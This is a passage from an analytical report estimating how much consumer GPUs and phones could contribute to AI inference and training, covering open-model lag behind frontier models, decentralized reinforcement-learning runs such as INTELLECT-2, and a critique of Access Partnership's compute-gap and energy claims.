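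Data centers lose some efficiency on such models too. With 32 users, each token using 4 of 128 experts chosen more or less at random, the chips have to read about 64 percent of the experts:

1 − (124 ÷ 128)^32 ≈ 0.64

Each expert they read then serves only one or two users, so operators need much larger groups of users to gain as much from sharing. If operators manage this, each H100's share of the work would be 25,000 × 8 ÷ 52 ≈ 3,800 tokens per second, and about 15,000 H100s could serve the billion people. That is 0.1 percent of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. Even if long conversations quadrupled the number of chips needed, the hardware would be a small part of one large developer's capacity.

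### How far home hardware lags

A pool of consumer devices is therefore much better suited to models that fit on one device, and its value depends on how good those models are. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on a single top gaming card match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It took the largest model that would fit, up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, and fitted one trend to the best of these models and another to the best models of any kind. The average gap was:

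| Measure | What it covers | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | broad multiple-choice knowledge | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | users' preferences between two answers | 12.4 |

The first three overlap, because the index includes the other two. The longer lag in users' preferences may better reflect practical experience, since Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The small models were catching up on that measure, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier. At these rates the gap would close in two or three years, but a model limited to 32 GB seems unlikely to keep gaining on models many times its size.

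This still seems to be Epoch AI's latest figure for consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a newer estimate, from May 2026, that open models lag the best closed ones by four months, but that estimate covers open models of any size, including those that need a server.

An RTX 5090 is also far from a typical card. Epoch AI's data allow a rough check for 8-billion-parameter models, which fit on an ordinary card. A version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini eight months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 74 percent, which GPT-4o had reached a year earlier. Small models look worse when ranked by user preference. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, ranked below the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

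The evidence for phones is weaker. Tunguz, an investor, writes that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o, which came out 23 months earlier. His comparison uses HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that leading models had nearly mastered by 2024. A phone model that matches GPT-4o on HumanEval may be well behind it on longer or less familiar tasks, so phone models probably lag leading models by at least two years.

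These tests mostly require a single answer. An agent that works for hours reads and writes far more text, so memory and bandwidth matter more, and the lag is probably longer for agents.

### Generating text for training

When a model writes text for its own further training, no user is waiting for the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The attempts can run on scattered devices while the training stays in one place.

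According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run collected attempts from over 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and was the largest decentralized run of its kind by the end of 2025. The run was asynchronous, meaning that nodes could keep generating attempts with a slightly old version of the model while receiving the new one. In such runs, the nodes' version is often two to five updates behind.

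The traffic suits home connections because the large transfers are downloads. An attempt of 20,000 tokens is about 80 kilobytes of text, which a home connection uploads in a hundredth of a second. The new weights are about 16 GB at 4 bits and take about 11 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second.

Most of the GPU time also goes to writing attempts rather than learning from them. Learning from an attempt takes about twice as many operations as writing it, but writing is slower because of the memory limit. INTELLECT-2 increased writing's share further by discarding groups of attempts that all scored the same, since the model can't learn from them which attempt was better. As a result, the nodes that wrote the attempts used four times as much computing power as the training nodes, or 80 percent of the total.

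Generating training data is probably the most promising way for consumer hardware to contribute to an advanced model, but the model still has to fit in memory. At 4 bits, QwQ-32B needs a card with about 24 GB, which few gaming PCs have. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project has also generated training data with models split among several nodes. Delays that would annoy a user matter less for this work, provided each group of nodes has enough attempts under way to keep its devices busy.

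### The industry's argument for phones

Companies that promote AI on phones mostly want each device to answer its own owner's questions rather than pool its computing power with others. This avoids the problems of consent, payment and network delay. *AI beyond data centers* (2025), a report from the consulting firm Access Partnership, argues that this approach could relieve a severe shortage of data centers.

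Access Partnership names no client for the report, but some of the report's evidence comes from companies with an interest in its conclusions. An industrial example comes from a press release by Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, and a comparison of response times comes from Kinara, which sells chips for running AI outside data centers.

The main claim is that by 2030 the world will need 32.8 "quettaFLOPs" of computing for inference and that data centers will supply 14.1, leaving a gap of 18.7. A quettaFLOP is 10^30 FLOP. Access Partnership defines FLOP as operations per second, but on that reading the gap would be:

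18.7 × 10^30 ÷ 1,979 × 10^12 ≈ 9.4 × 10^15 H100s

That is more than a million H100s for every person on Earth. The chart in the report is labeled "annual demand", and as operations per year the numbers make sense:

18.7 × 10^30 ÷ 31.6 million seconds ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations per second

5.9 × 10^23 ÷ 1,979 × 10^12 ≈ 300 million H100e

The electricity estimate supports the same conclusion. Access Partnership expects data centers to need 596 TWh a year to close the gap. At 1,750 watts each, 300 million H100s would use about 4,600 TWh a year, so the estimate assumes hardware about eight times as efficient as the H100, which is optimistic for 2030 but not absurd.

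The demand figure is harder to reproduce. The appendix starts from 25 quettaFLOPs for generative AI in 2030, says this is 40 percent of all AI demand, and subtracts 10 to 25 percent for training:

25 ÷ 0.40 = 62.5

62.5 × 0.75 to 62.5 × 0.90 ≈ 47 to 56

The chart has 32.8. On the report's own assumptions, the gap would be 33 to 42 quettaFLOPs instead of 18.7.

Consumer devices couldn't fill even the smaller gap. If the fleet's 31 million H100e grow 35 percent a year, they will reach about 140 million by the end of 2030. That is less than half of the 300 million needed, which would have to run at full speed all year. At 5 percent of peak, the devices would supply 7 million, or about 2 percent of the gap. Access Partnership also counts drones, robots and other connected machines, but these would have to add far more computing power than all the phones and PCs to change the result.

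Its claim that moving AI onto devices cuts electricity use by around 90 percent also looks doubtful. A phone that draws 7 watts and generates 6 tokens per second uses 0.32 kWh per million tokens with the 8-billion-parameter model. An H100, including its share of the electricity for cooling and other equipment, uses 0.02 kWh with short conversations and 0.08 with long ones. The phone therefore uses 4 to 17 times as much for the same work. It could save electricity only by replacing a much larger model. If electricity use rises in proportion to active parameters, Mistral Large 4 would need 0.13 to 0.53 kWh in a data center, so replacing it with the smaller model on a phone would save at most 40 percent.

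The cost to the owner is small either way. A million tokens cost about 5 cents in electricity on the phone, while Mistral AI charges $2.10 for a million output tokens from Mistral Large 4. Battery drain is the bigger concern, since writing 5,000 tokens would take 14 minutes and use a little over a tenth of a typical charge.

Access Partnership's other arguments don't depend on the size of the gap. A model on the phone works without a connection, keeps private data on the device and can respond without waiting for a server. These are good reasons to run small models locally, but they are weakest in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, where Access Partnership expects them to matter most and forecasts that data centers will leave 98 percent of demand unmet. Many people there own entry-level phones, which have too little memory for an 8-billion-parameter model and would run a smaller one slowly.
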